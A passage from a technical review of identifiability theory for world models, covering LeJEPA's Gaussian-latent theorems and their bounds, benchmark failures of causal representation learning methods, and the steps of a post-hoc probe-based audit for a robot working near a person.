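2. **Nonlinear functions of the latents fade faster.** Take the centered square of the cup's position, z₁² − 1. The average of z₁′² − 1, given the present position, is ρ²z₁² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²(z₁² − 1). The square therefore has correlation ρ² with its next value. The same calculation for z₁³ − 3z₁ gives ρ³. These are the Hermite polynomials of degree 2 and 3, and in general a Hermite polynomial of degree d has correlation ρ^d. A product of two latents, such as z₁z₂, counts as degree 2.

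3. **Every learned latent is a sum of these polynomials.** Any function of Gaussian variables with finite variance has such an expansion. Let w_d be the share of a learned latent's variance at degree d, so that the shares add up to one.

4. **Different polynomials do not interact.** The expected next value of each polynomial is a multiple of the polynomial itself, and different polynomials are uncorrelated. The correlation of the learned latent is therefore w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, with no cross terms.

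5. **Only a linear function reaches the maximum.** The sum is a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, and ρ is the largest of these. The average equals ρ only if w₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, a latent that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882 and falls short of the 0.9 that a linear one achieves.

6. **The linear map must be a rotation or reflection.** At the optimum h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. The learned latents are uncorrelated and have variance one, which makes QQᵀ the identity matrix.

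The minimum loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and only encoders of this form reach it. The latents they learn follow the same rule as the true ones, with the same ρ, so these encoders also recover the dynamics.

The Hermite expansion closes two gaps that Klindt and colleagues point out in a shorter argument from information theory. In that argument, processing z and z′ separately cannot increase the information they share, and for jointly Gaussian variables this information depends only on the correlation, so no encoder should be able to raise the correlation above ρ. The first gap is that a nonlinear encoder's outputs at the two times need not be jointly Gaussian. The second is that the argument does not rule out a nonlinear encoder that achieves the same correlation as the linear ones.

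The proof relies throughout on the true latents being Gaussian, but it requires SIGReg only to whiten the learned latents, meaning that they are centered and uncorrelated, with variance one. Older methods that constrain only the covariance of the representation therefore have the same guarantee under the same assumptions about the world.

### Only Gaussian latents, within a class of worlds

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. They consider worlds whose latents are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a deterministic step plus independent noise. If every optimal whitened encoder for such a world is linear, the latents are Gaussian.

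In the argument, each latent is a continuous random process with constant noise strength K and density p. The slowest-changing feature φ of such a process satisfies K(pφ′)′/p = −λφ for some positive λ. A linear encoder is optimal only if the slowest feature is the latent itself, φ = z. Then φ′ = 1 and the equation becomes K(log p)′ = −λz. The slope of log p is therefore linear in z, so log p is a downward parabola and p is Gaussian.

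For any other density in this class, the slowest feature still increases with the latent, but nonlinearly. If all the latents share one distribution and one kind of dynamics, Klindt and colleagues expect LeJEPA to recover a rotation of these warped latents, although they leave the rigorous proof to future work. If they are right, a linear probe could not recover a true latent exactly, because it can only take a weighted sum of the learned latents.

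This uniqueness result holds only within the class it considers. Quantities that wrap around, such as joint angles and camera directions, do not lie on a straight line, and adding independent noise to their coordinates makes little sense. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such spaces. It proves that if the true latents are uniform on a sphere and the training target is the same sphere, the optimal encoder again recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. In tests on rendered images, using the matching target in each case, a linear probe recovered the latents with an R² of 0.995 for a robot with a Gaussian position and 0.998 for an object seen from a uniformly random direction.

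So a developer can choose a target other than a Gaussian, but has to know the shape of the latent space to choose well. Training can fail even with the correct target. Nicollier and colleagues did ten such runs for an arm with two freely rotating joints. Five reached an R² of 0.996, while the other five averaged 0.597, which the researchers attribute to poor local minima. All of these theorems describe the best possible encoder and don't guarantee that training will find it.

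### When training stops short of the optimum

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues prove an approximate version. Let δ be the alignment gap, the amount by which the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance. Let ε be the whitening error, which is the distance between the covariance matrix of the learned latents and the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences of their entries). Then some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

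E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

D limits how nonlinear the encoder can be. Each unit of linear variance adds 2(1 − ρ) to the alignment loss, and each unit of nonlinear variance adds at least 2(1 − ρ²). The difference is at least 2ρ(1 − ρ), so a gap of δ allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The second term limits how far the linear part can be from a rotation. The whitening error contributes ε to this, and the nonlinear part can account for up to D of the covariance. The linear and nonlinear errors are uncorrelated, so their squares add.

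Suppose δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1. With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so D = 0.1 and the bound is 0.1 + 0.2² = 0.14. With ρ = 0.99, the denominator falls to 0.0198, so D rises to 0.91 and the bound to about 1.9. For a world with two latents, whose total variance is 2, that bound is close to no guarantee.

Closely spaced frames can be good training data, but the optimizer has to get proportionally closer to the minimum loss, because even a badly distorted encoder has a small loss when successive frames are nearly identical. With two latents, the minimum loss is 0.4 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. A loss 0.018 above the minimum is 4.5% too high in the first case and 45% too high in the second, so the second encoder is much further from optimal. In a search over settings with two latents, Klindt and colleagues found the best recovery at ρ = 0.9 and 0.95.

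The limit on the nonlinear part is tighter in the spherical case. In a Gaussian world, the strongest nonlinear competitor has correlation ρ², partly because the distance from the origin varies and its square is a slow feature. On a sphere that distance is constant. Nicollier and colleagues' formula gives the strongest competitor a correlation of ρ³ on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions. With ρ = 0.9 and the same gap of 0.018, the limit falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. This advantage shrinks as the dimension grows.

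The formula is hard to apply to a real scene. A developer can measure the loss and the covariance of the learned latents, but δ also depends on ρ, a property of the true latents. The bound is also an average over states, so the error can still be large in a rare state.

Klindt and colleagues conclude from their runs that whitening takes almost no effort and alignment is the hard part. Das and Chaudhari (2026) are more critical of the Gaussian constraint in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They find that SIGReg cannot reach its target in practice and that the alignment objective conflicts with it, because alignment makes a representation's length depend on its direction, while the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. On natural images, Klindt and colleagues also measured a departure from Gaussianity about 160 times larger than sampling noise would produce, though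 the covariance was fairly close to the identity.

This conflict does not undermine the approximate theorem, which requires only whitening. But in a Gaussian world the two objectives do not compete, because the encoder that minimizes the alignment loss has exactly Gaussian outputs. A persistent conflict therefore suggests that pairs of natural images do not come from the kind of world the theorem describes.

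### Experiments in which the assumptions hold

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated worlds with 2 to 4,096 Gaussian latents, all with ρ = 0.95. A fixed random network scrambled the latents into observations, and the encoder had the architecture of that network's inverse. They compared SIGReg with VICReg, which constrains only the variances and covariances of the representation, and with InfoNCE, which pushes apart the representations of unrelated observations. They scored each encoder by the R² of a linear map from the learned latents to the true ones.

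| Latents and batch size | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, batch of 256 | 0.781 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.951 |
| 64, batch of 256 | 0.737 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.648 |
| 2,048, batch of 256 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batch of 256 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| 4,096, batch of 1,024 | 0.768 | 0.9994 | not tested | not tested |

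The failure at 4,096 latents occurred because a batch of 256 has fewer samples than dimensions, so its covariance matrix cannot be close to the identity however good the encoder is. Increasing the batch to 1,024 fixed this for SIGReg. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's poor results to the fixed width of their similarity measure, which returned zero for every pair in high dimensions and left no training signal.

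These results are strong, but the test was easy. The encoder had exactly the right architecture, and training used fresh samples at every step. The scrambling was also fairly mild, since a linear map from the raw observations already explained about three quarters of the variance. R² was about 0.99 with a general-purpose encoder network and eight latents, and 0.95 on rendered images of a simulated two-joint arm with Gaussian joint angles.

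### Planning with rotated latents

Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner working with a rotated representation, h(z) = Qz, chooses the same actions, at the same expected cost, as one working with the true state, as long as its costs are rotation-invariant. This means that the cost of a state and an action stays the same under any rotation or reflection of the state.

Goal-reaching satisfies this condition if the goal rotates along with the state. An operator can show the robot an image of the desired scene, and the planner can minimize the distance between the predicted latents and the encoded goal. Rotations preserve distances, so nobody needs to know Q. In a test on the simulated arm with 30 start-goal pairs, straight paths through the learned latents were statistically indistinguishable from paths through the true joint angles.

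Keeping half a meter away from a person is a different kind of requirement because it refers to particular coordinates. Suppose the cup and the person are both at position 1 (z₁ = z₂ = 1), so the distance between them is zero. If the learned latents are rotated by 45 degrees, they are u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.41. A planner that applied |z₁ − z₂| to the learned latents would calculate a separation of 1.41 and treat the scene as safe. The planning theorem therefore covers many of the goals an engineer might set but few of the safety predicates.

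The theorem also takes the effects of actions as given. It uses the true transition function, translated into the learned coordinates, and Klindt and colleagues state that they do not prove a model will learn this function.

### What the Lean proofs check

Klindt and colleagues checked all four theorems with the proof assistant Lean. For the main theorem, Lean verified that the weighted average of powers of ρ cannot exceed ρ, that equality forces the learned latent to be linear, and that the minimum loss follows. It also verified the algebra showing that a linear slowest feature implies a linear slope of log p, the upper bound D on nonlinear variance, and the equality of planning costs.

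The proofs take some results as axioms, mostly because Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain them in a usable form. These include the ρ^d rule for Hermite polynomials, the fact that p is Gaussian if the slope of log p is linear, and a matrix inequality in the approximate bound. They are textbook mathematics, so it is reasonable to assume them.

Lean cannot check whether the premises describe the intended class of worlds. Klindt and colleagues wrongly stated in the first version of their paper that Gaussian latents with additive noise must follow the rule with ρ and fresh noise, and they corrected this in the revised version with a counterexample. Suppose that at each step the cup's position changes sign if it is within one standard deviation of the center, and then follows the usual rule. The position stays Gaussian, but with ρ = 0.9 its correlation with its next value is only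 0.54. Its centered square, which ignores the sign, still has a correlation of 0.81 with its next value, so a whitened encoder with one output would do better by learning the square than the position.

The main theorem is unaffected, since the rule is one of its premises. The revised paper also shows that the rule holds if the latents are continuous random processes with constant noise strength. But anyone relying on the theorem needs evidence both that the latents are Gaussian and that they move according to the rule.

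### Worlds with actions

A robot needs to predict the effects of its commands, but basic LeJEPA has neither commands nor a predictor. Klindt and colleagues added a predictor to their eight-latent test and found almost no change in recovery of the latents (an R² of 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a neural network). They could not prove that adding a predictor would always leave recovery intact, because a flexible predictor might compensate for a distorted encoder.

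The theorem by Zhang and colleagues from the previous section covers models that have a predictor and take commands. It assumes that the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state and a is the command. The model has an encoder with a standard Gaussian output and a predictor F, which estimates the next representation from the current one and the command and can be as flexible as the developer likes. Two numbers determine whether training identifies the world's latent variables.

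The representation margin measures whether the true latents are easier to predict than nonlinear functions of them. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Each latent has a total variance of one, so if R is diagonal, its entries are the shares of each latent's next value that the present state and command predict. The margin is

λmin(R) − λmax(R)²,

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The least predictable direction in the state has a predictable share of λmin. By the same Hermite argument as before, no function of degree 2 or higher has a predictable share above λmax². If the margin is positive, every true latent is more predictable than every nonlinear competitor, and the best encoder is again a rotation or reflection.

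The condition can easily fail. If R = diag(0.9, 0.85), the margin is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 and the guarantee holds. If R = diag(0.9, 0.5), the margin is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31 and the guarantee does not hold. The second case might describe a precise robot arm next to a somewhat unpredictable person. The square of the arm's position is 81% predictable, compared with 50% for the person's position, so a model with room for two latents could lower its prediction error by representing the arm's position and its square and leaving the person out.

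SIGReg discourages this because a variable and its square are not jointly Gaussian, but the proof no longer excludes distorted encoders. Klindt and colleagues derive an equivalent limit for LeJEPA without actions. When they tested latents that change at very different speeds, the encoder replaced the fast latent with the square of the slow one.

Without actions, the condition means that the fastest latent must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. In the examples above, the ratio of speeds would be about 1.5 for diag(0.9, 0.85) and 6.6 for diag(0.9, 0.5). Recording more frames per second does not help, because it makes every latent more predictable but does not change the ratio. A scene with a parked trolley, a moving arm and a person's hands could easily have speeds that differ by far more than a factor of two.

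The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Zhang and colleagues varied the margin from −0.26 to 0.24 in worlds with two latents, using four ways of scrambling the observations and five runs for each. The errors in the latents and dynamics fell steadily as the margin rose, with no jump at zero.

The size of the margin matters as well as its sign, because in the approximate version of the theorem, the bound on the encoder's error is proportional to its excess loss divided by the margin. A margin of 0.04 multiplies the excess loss by 25. The largest possible margin, 0.25, multiplies it by 4 and requires every latent to be exactly half predictable. The theorem also contains constants whose values Zhang and colleagues do not give, so unlike the bound for LeJEPA, it does not provide a number that an engineer could use in a safety case.

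### Commands that the robot rarely tries

The theorem also requires the commands to vary when the state is fixed. Zhang and colleagues measure this variation with the action-excitation margin, which must be positive. They average the covariance of the command given the state over states, and the margin is the smallest eigenvalue of that average.

A small positive excitation margin satisfies that theorem but is still dangerous in practice. For example, a robot's software might nearly always issue the same command in a given state, with random deviations of standard deviation 0.1. One extra unit of command moves the gripper 0.5 units to the right. A faulty predictor could be correct about the usual command but predict that an extra unit moves the gripper 0.5 units to the left.

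The prediction is wrong by the size of the deviation. On the training data, this adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared error, which a developer could easily miss. But a planner compares commands that the robot has seldom used. If it considers deviations with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is 1, as large as the total variance of the gripper's position. The error grows by a factor of 100, which is one divided by the excitation margin of 0.01.

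Zhang and colleagues prove that a rich enough predictor class always contains a predictor with this amplification. They do not prove that training will produce one, but a verifier that relied on such a predictor would repeat its mistake.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. When the commands had no random variation, the models accurately predicted the results of the usual commands but made large errors on others. The learned latents were accurate throughout, so the errors came from the learned effects of commands. A planner then chose among 210 command sequences to reach each of 180 goals. Its average distance from the goal fell sharply as the variation increased, and was almost zero when the commands varied freely.

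### From a rotation to separate latents

All of these guarantees recover the latents only up to a rotation. Mixing latents with different speeds leaves traces in the data that could help separate them, but LeJEPA's loss does not use those traces. For example, if the cup has ρ = 0.9 and the person has ρ = 0.85, the correlations add up to 1.75. After a 45-degree rotation, both learned latents have a correlation of 0.875, so the total is the same. Klindt and colleagues describe an older method that extracts the slowest latent, removes all nonlinear functions of it, and repeats. This separates latents with distinct speeds, but errors accumulate with each round, and they put its practical limit at about six latents. DSReg instead separates latents in a model that has already been trained.

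Actions can also make latents identifiable during training. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that a JEPA can recover each latent separately if the actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. Their training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next representation and high entropy in the representations, which prevents the encoder from discarding information. With d latents, the theorem requires 2d + 1 suitable actions, or 41 for 20 latents. This matches the number of auxiliary settings required in the previous section, since each action in effect creates a new setting.

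If the noise is Gaussian, the actions must change both the mean and the variance of each latent's next value. In simulations with these properties, Liu and colleagues raised the MCC from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. Recovery of the latents was worse when the actions changed only the means or only the variances.

They also measured how much the distinction matters for existing models. In one visual control environment, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from a standard JEPA-style model with an R² of 0.989, but the model's MCC was only 0.485, so its latents were still mixed.

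Liu and colleagues' condition is demanding for the robot next to a person. It applies to every latent, so the robot's actions must change how the person moves. If the person ignores the robot, the theorem does not apply. Even when it applies, each learned latent may have a warped scale, so a developer would have to calibrate the scales before enforcing a half-meter separation.

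## How identifiable methods behave when their assumptions fail

An identifiability theorem applies only to data that meet its assumptions, and real recordings seldom meet all of them. Most tests on simulated worlds cannot show how a method behaves when its assumptions fail, because each team generates data to suit its own method. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tested three methods on a physical device.

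### The light tunnel

The device is a long chamber with a light source at one end, two polarizing filters on rotating frames, a camera and several sensors. The true latents are its five control inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. A computer sets these inputs, so the researchers could draw them from any distribution and log every intervention. They satisfied each method's assumptions about the latents exactly, so any violation had to come from the real optics and electronics.

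Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to LED brightness, except where the camera overexposes. The polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant for leakage. That factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections off the frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. A small network trained on 5,000 labeled images predicted the five inputs with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to predict them.

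The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, needs a passive recording and one intervention on each latent. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 images from each of these six conditions. Over five runs, its average MCC was 0.285. They then replaced the device with a deterministic simulator that received the same inputs, and the MCC rose to 0.891. The number of errors in the learned causal graph fell from 7.6 to 2. On the real images, the runs produced very different graphs, and none of 54 hyperparameter settings had an average MCC above 0.36.

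A score of 0.285 is lower than mixing alone would usually produce. If five latents are independent, an encoder that recovers them up to a rotation scores at least 1/√5, or about 0.45. The tunnel's inputs were correlated, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the encoder lost information as well as mixing it.

Gamella and colleagues blame noise in the mixing process. The LEDs regulate their brightness by flickering 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera's exposure, and the camera also adds noise. The polarizer angles change the relative strength of both effects. Two images taken with identical inputs therefore differ, and not by a simple additive error, but the method's implementation assumes that the same latents always give the same image. The method also has to detect interventions in the latent space, a delicate statistical task that noise makes harder.

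This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, because the simulator removes the noise and also smooths away some fine detail in the halo. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

The multiview method learns from several simultaneous recordings and recovers only the latents they share. When the researchers paired the camera with electrical and light sensors that respond only to the LEDs, the method recovered the three colors fairly well, with an R² of about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. When they paired the camera with a sensor for one polarizer's angle, the R² for that angle was only about 0.4.

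The second task should have been easier, because the angle sensor's reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle, which satisfies the theory's assumptions. Different LED settings can produce similar electrical and light readings, which violates them. The encoder for the angle sensor worked, but the image encoder failed to recover the angles. When the researchers trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered both angles with an R² of 0.993. The method did about equally well on real and simulated data, so noise doesn't explain the failure.

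CITRIS, the temporal method, did worst. It learns from a sequence labelled with the variable, if any, that an intervention changed at each step, and its theory explicitly allows for noisy observations. After training on 80,000 steps, the latents assigned to each input predicted that input with an average R² of 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data. In both cases, the highest R² for latents predicting an input they were not assigned to was over 0.6. However, Gamella and colleagues left out a model-selection step from the original work because it uses the true latents, which would not be available in a real application.

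Gamella and colleagues wrote in their abstract at a 2025 conference that all three methods failed to recover the latents. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and others, they changed this to say that the methods failed to recover the latents consistently. The new wording is more accurate for the multiview method, which did recover the colors.

No later method appears to have passed the test. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset, but its model is given the LED settings and predicts how a light sensor responds to the red LED, so it does not have to recover any latents from images. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) offers a theory for noisily related observations, which is closer to what the tunnel requires. Its image experiments recovered most of the relevant latents up to a linear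 map and a shift, but they used rendered scenes, and the results depended on how the researchers estimated entropy.

### Realistic scenes without the required data

The light tunnel violates assumptions about the camera, while *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mostly violates assumptions about the latents and the available data. The benchmark has about 200,000 rendered images, plus videos, from 24 simulated scenes that include robots and traffic. Chen, Deng and colleagues ran four methods on three image scenes (a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting) without arranging the data to suit any of the methods.

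| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Sufficient change | 0.577 | 0.913 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.432 | 0.973 |
| Multiview | 0.400 | 0.845 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.256 | 0.322 |

None of the four methods that used no labels reached an average MCC of 0.6, although three had a high R². The latents of those three contained most of the information, but in a mixed form. The theory predicts this for the contrastive and multiview methods, because it guarantees only that they recover groups of latents.

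The sufficient-change method is guaranteed to separate the latents only if the data has at least 2n + 1 different domains, where n is the number of latents that vary between domains. The scenes had four domains, enough for only one such latent. When Chen and colleagues rendered 40,040 new images of the spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. This is good evidence that having too few domains was part of the problem, and that the theorem's requirement is useful for deciding what data to collect.

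Incorrect domain labels did more damage than missing domains. In a separate test on images of people in rooms, using only one scene slightly reduced the method's performance, but wrong scene labels led to an R² of −6.77, far worse than always guessing the average. A developer who uses site or shift records as an auxiliary variable therefore has to make sure the records are accurate.

Video was harder still, with five temporal methods scoring MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25 on falling objects and 0.19 to 0.25 on a robot working in a study. Changing the training task alone may not fix this kind of failure. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) kept the causal constraints fixed on the same benchmark and varied the accompanying task. In one comparison, a contrastive task gave an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of only 0.36.

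### One robot arm, sampled in two ways

LeJEPA's guarantee is weaker, since it covers recovering the latents only up to a rotation, but it also depends on how the developer collects the data. Klindt and colleagues obtained their R² of 0.95 on the simulated Reacher arm with joint angles drawn from a Gaussian. They then took shoulder and wrist angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm, rendered the images in the same way, and varied the number of frames between the two images in each training pair.

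| Frames between images | Correlation over time (shoulder, wrist) | R² for shoulder | R² for wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.999, 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981, 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915, 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues report that the total R² for these results never exceeds 0.5, which measures how well the true angles predict the learned latents. The linear probe in the table instead predicts the angles from the latents, and with the best spacing it recovers both joints with an R² of about 0.8. So the policy's data made recovery much worse but did not always prevent it. A developer who chose closely spaced frames would not have recovered the wrist at all.

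Several assumptions failed at once. The policy preferred two wrist positions, so the wrist's distribution had two peaks. The shoulder angle was more than half a turn from zero in 13.6% of cases, and an arm at 190 degrees looks the same as one at −170 degrees. With two frames between images, the correlations imply that the wrist also changed roughly four times as fast as the shoulder, well beyond the factor of two that the theory allows for Gaussian latents. We cannot tell from this experiment which violation did the most harm.

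Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. An engineer can make a robot's arm move this way, but not a person across the table, who moves with a purpose, as the robot's policy does.

A separate experiment, in worlds with two latents, changed only the distribution of the latents. The distribution's shape parameter ranged from 1/8 (very heavy tails) through 2 (Gaussian) to 32 (nearly uniform). Linear recovery was best for Gaussian latents under all three training objectives and all four ways of scrambling the observations, as the theory predicts. VICReg, which constrains only variances and covariances, failed on heavy-tailed latents. SIGReg and InfoNCE continued to do well over a wide range of shapes, and SIGReg lost little accuracy when the latents were moderately non-Gaussian.

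Klindt and colleagues also tested encoders with the wrong number of outputs, M, in a world with eight latents. When M was below eight, the overall R² was about M/8, because the encoder preserved only M directions in the latent space. The researchers do not know what determines which directions it keeps, so an undersized model of the table scene might keep everything except the person.

The developer can detect this problem without knowing the true latents. The participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the learned latents, measures how many dimensions the model effectively uses. In these experiments, it equaled M until M reached the true number of latents, and fell below M after that. A developer could therefore keep adding outputs until the ratio falls below M, although Klindt and colleagues have tested this only in simple simulated worlds.

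### Which assumptions can a developer check?

These experiments suggest sorting assumptions by what a developer can do about them.

| What the developer can do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Refute the assumption with data | Commands vary when the state is the same; identical settings give identical images; the encoder has enough outputs |
| Enforce it by design | Each intervention changes one variable; there are enough different settings; the robot's own joint angles are Gaussian |
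| Neither, with camera recordings alone | The latents that matter are Gaussian or independent; the images determine the whole state; an intervention left every hidden variable's mechanism alone |

The same assumption can belong in different rows depending on the setting. In the light tunnel, the experimenters could choose independent inputs and measure whether the images revealed them, but nobody can do either with a logged video of a street. Acartürk and colleagues add that each assumption may be reasonable in some setting, but a real system is unlikely to satisfy them all.

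Gaussian latents are the most important example in the last row. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be anywhere on a table one meter long, and let p be its position in meters. Let q be the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile as p, so that p = Φ(q), where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. A world with latent p and a world with latent q produce exactly the same images if the second world's camera function first converts q into p, so we can't tell from video which is the "real" latent.

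If q follows the rule that LeJEPA requires, LeJEPA will recover q, not p. Moving q from 0 to 1 moves the cup 34 centimeters, but moving q from 1 to 2 moves it only 14. A developer who assumed that equal changes in the latent meant equal distances would misjudge distances by a factor of more than two, even though training had succeeded and the theorem applied.

Recordings can still refute the weaker claim that *some* set of coordinates makes the world Gaussian with the required dynamics. If such coordinates exist, a fully trained encoder will have Gaussian outputs. The non-Gaussian outputs on natural images therefore count against this claim, though imperfect training could also produce them. Even if the outputs were perfectly Gaussian, the developer would not know whether the coordinates were those used in the safety requirement.

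*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls latents statistically identifiable if equally good models share them, and structurally identifiable if they also match the process that generated the data. A proof of statistical identifiability implies structural identifiability only if the true process has the form the model assumes.

Klindt and colleagues accept that whether real latents are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone", but they give two reasons to expect that they are. A Gaussian assumes the least about a variable with a given mean and variance, and quantities that sum many small influences tend to be Gaussian. They rightly describe these as "arguments rather than evidence". The Reacher's wrist is a counterexample to the second argument, because a goal-directed policy can put it in two positions more often than others, however many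 small influences act on the arm.

An outside instrument can show whether any variable it measures is Gaussian. Sensors in the joints do this for the arm's angles, and in a laboratory a motion-capture system could do it for the person. But those measurements are also labels, which a developer could use to train the model directly or to audit it.

A theorem that depends on a premise nobody can check can justify no more confidence in its conclusion than the developer has in the premise. If a developer is 80% sure that the latents are Gaussian in the relevant units and that the other conditions hold, the theorem justifies being 80% sure that the best encoder recovers the latents. Any further confidence has to come from experiments on what happens when the premise is false. The theorem doesn't certify a particular model, but it is still valuable as a guide to collecting data, as the CausalVerse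 result with additional domains illustrates.

### Weak estimators and approximate theorems

Defenders of identifiable methods can reasonably object that many of these failures seem to come from fragile training procedures, so they are weak evidence about the theorems, and better engineering might fix them. CITRIS failed on deterministic simulated data as well as on real data. The multiview method's image encoder missed angles that it was able to represent. Contrastive causal representation learning stopped working when the noise in the tunnel's causal model had a nonzero mean, which is only a shift in the inputs.

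Gamella and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to a wrong assumption about the data, and suspect that the other two methods failed because of both wrong assumptions and poor optimization. They argue that the field's theory is already quite advanced, and that researchers should put equal effort into reliable implementations. This is encouraging for the long-term prospects of identifiable training, but it does not help a developer today, who cannot observe the true latents and so would find it hard to notice either kind of failure.

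Another reply is that assumptions need to hold only approximately. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) argues that identifiability results can matter in practice only if this is true. It proves a robustness result for mixing functions that fall slightly outside the assumed class, which its authors believe is the first for nonlinear mixing. The result does not cover latents that are not quite independent or datasets of limited size. The paper also warns that some identifiability results have no meaningful approximate version, so a tiny violation can remove the guarantee.

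*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* describes two regimes for recovering a subspace of latents. If the error in the assumed structure is smaller than a gap between certain spectral values, recovery remains exact. If the error is larger than the gap, the paper's theorem bounds how far the learned representation can be from a correct one. Developers need this kind of result, but using it requires an estimate of how wrong the assumed structure is.

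The approximate theorem for LeJEPA assumes an exactly Gaussian world and allows only for imperfect training, so it does not fill this gap. Klindt and colleagues nevertheless suggest that it makes their arguments for Gaussian latents unnecessary.

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should change how it builds its theories. Klindt is also a co-author, so the critics include two of the three people who later proved the LeJEPA theorem. They point out that existing theorems usually assume infinite data and training that reaches the global optimum, and do not cover initialization. The theorems' assumptions about how the data is generated are also often unrealistic. For example, one well-known result for contrastive learning assumes that two versions of an image differ by a small random displacement, equally likely in every direction. This poorly describes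 the large crops that make the method work in practice.

Reizinger and colleagues note that models with enough latent dimensions and training time sometimes recover the latent variables even when no theorem guarantees it. They want theorists to base their assumptions about the world on measurements, to study limited data and training dynamics, and to build large synthetic datasets with known latents. They use "Singular Identifiability Theory" as an umbrella term for the resulting theory, which they say does not yet exist.

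## How a freely trained world model is audited

A post-hoc audit requires measurements of the quantities that matter, but not the assumptions about the world that identifiable training depends on. The world doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the auditor doesn't have to send the person at the table to random positions.

### The steps of an audit

For the robot arm, the cup and the person, an audit goes roughly as follows.

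1. **Freeze the model.** The auditor fixes the weights, so that every result concerns the model that will run on the robot. If the developer trains the model further, the auditor has to start again.

2. **Collect states with known values.** The auditor records images together with the true positions and speeds, which come from a simulator or from a motion-capture system in a laboratory. If nobody crouches in these recordings, the audit provides no evidence about crouching people.

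3. **Train probes.** A linear probe predicts each known quantity as a weighted sum of the latents, and a nonlinear probe predicts it with a small neural network. A probe that does well on held-out recordings shows that the latents contain the information. It doesn't show that the model uses it. If only the nonlinear probe does well, the latents may hold the quantity in a curved code, or the probe may have computed it from other things. The auditor has to hold out whole recordings, because neighboring frames are so alike that a probe could otherwise score well from memory.

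4. **Compare rollouts.** The auditor encodes a starting image and runs the transition function forward through the recorded commands, with no further images. The predicted latents should match the latents that the encoder produces from the images recorded later. This tests the transition function, which probes on encoded images never touch. It also needs no labels, so an auditor can do it with any log that includes commands. However, it says nothing about what the latents mean.

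5. **Change a latent.** The auditor overwrites whatever the probe reads as the person's position and lets the model continue. If the predicted future changes as it would if the person had stood elsewhere, the model uses that part of its latents. If nothing changes, the model may ignore it or may hold a second copy.

### Why decoding a quantity does not show that the model uses it

Researchers have relied heavily on the third step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a wide range of information in neural networks. They add that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

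A linear probe can find a pendulum's energy in a hidden layer of a world model even if no later layer computes it. In suitable units, the energy is v²/2 − cos θ, where v is the pendulum's speed and θ its angle from the lowest point. The model needs θ and v to predict the pendulum's motion, but not the energy. Still, a hidden layer that computes many functions of θ and v will probably contain some that add up to the energy, and the probe can find that sum.

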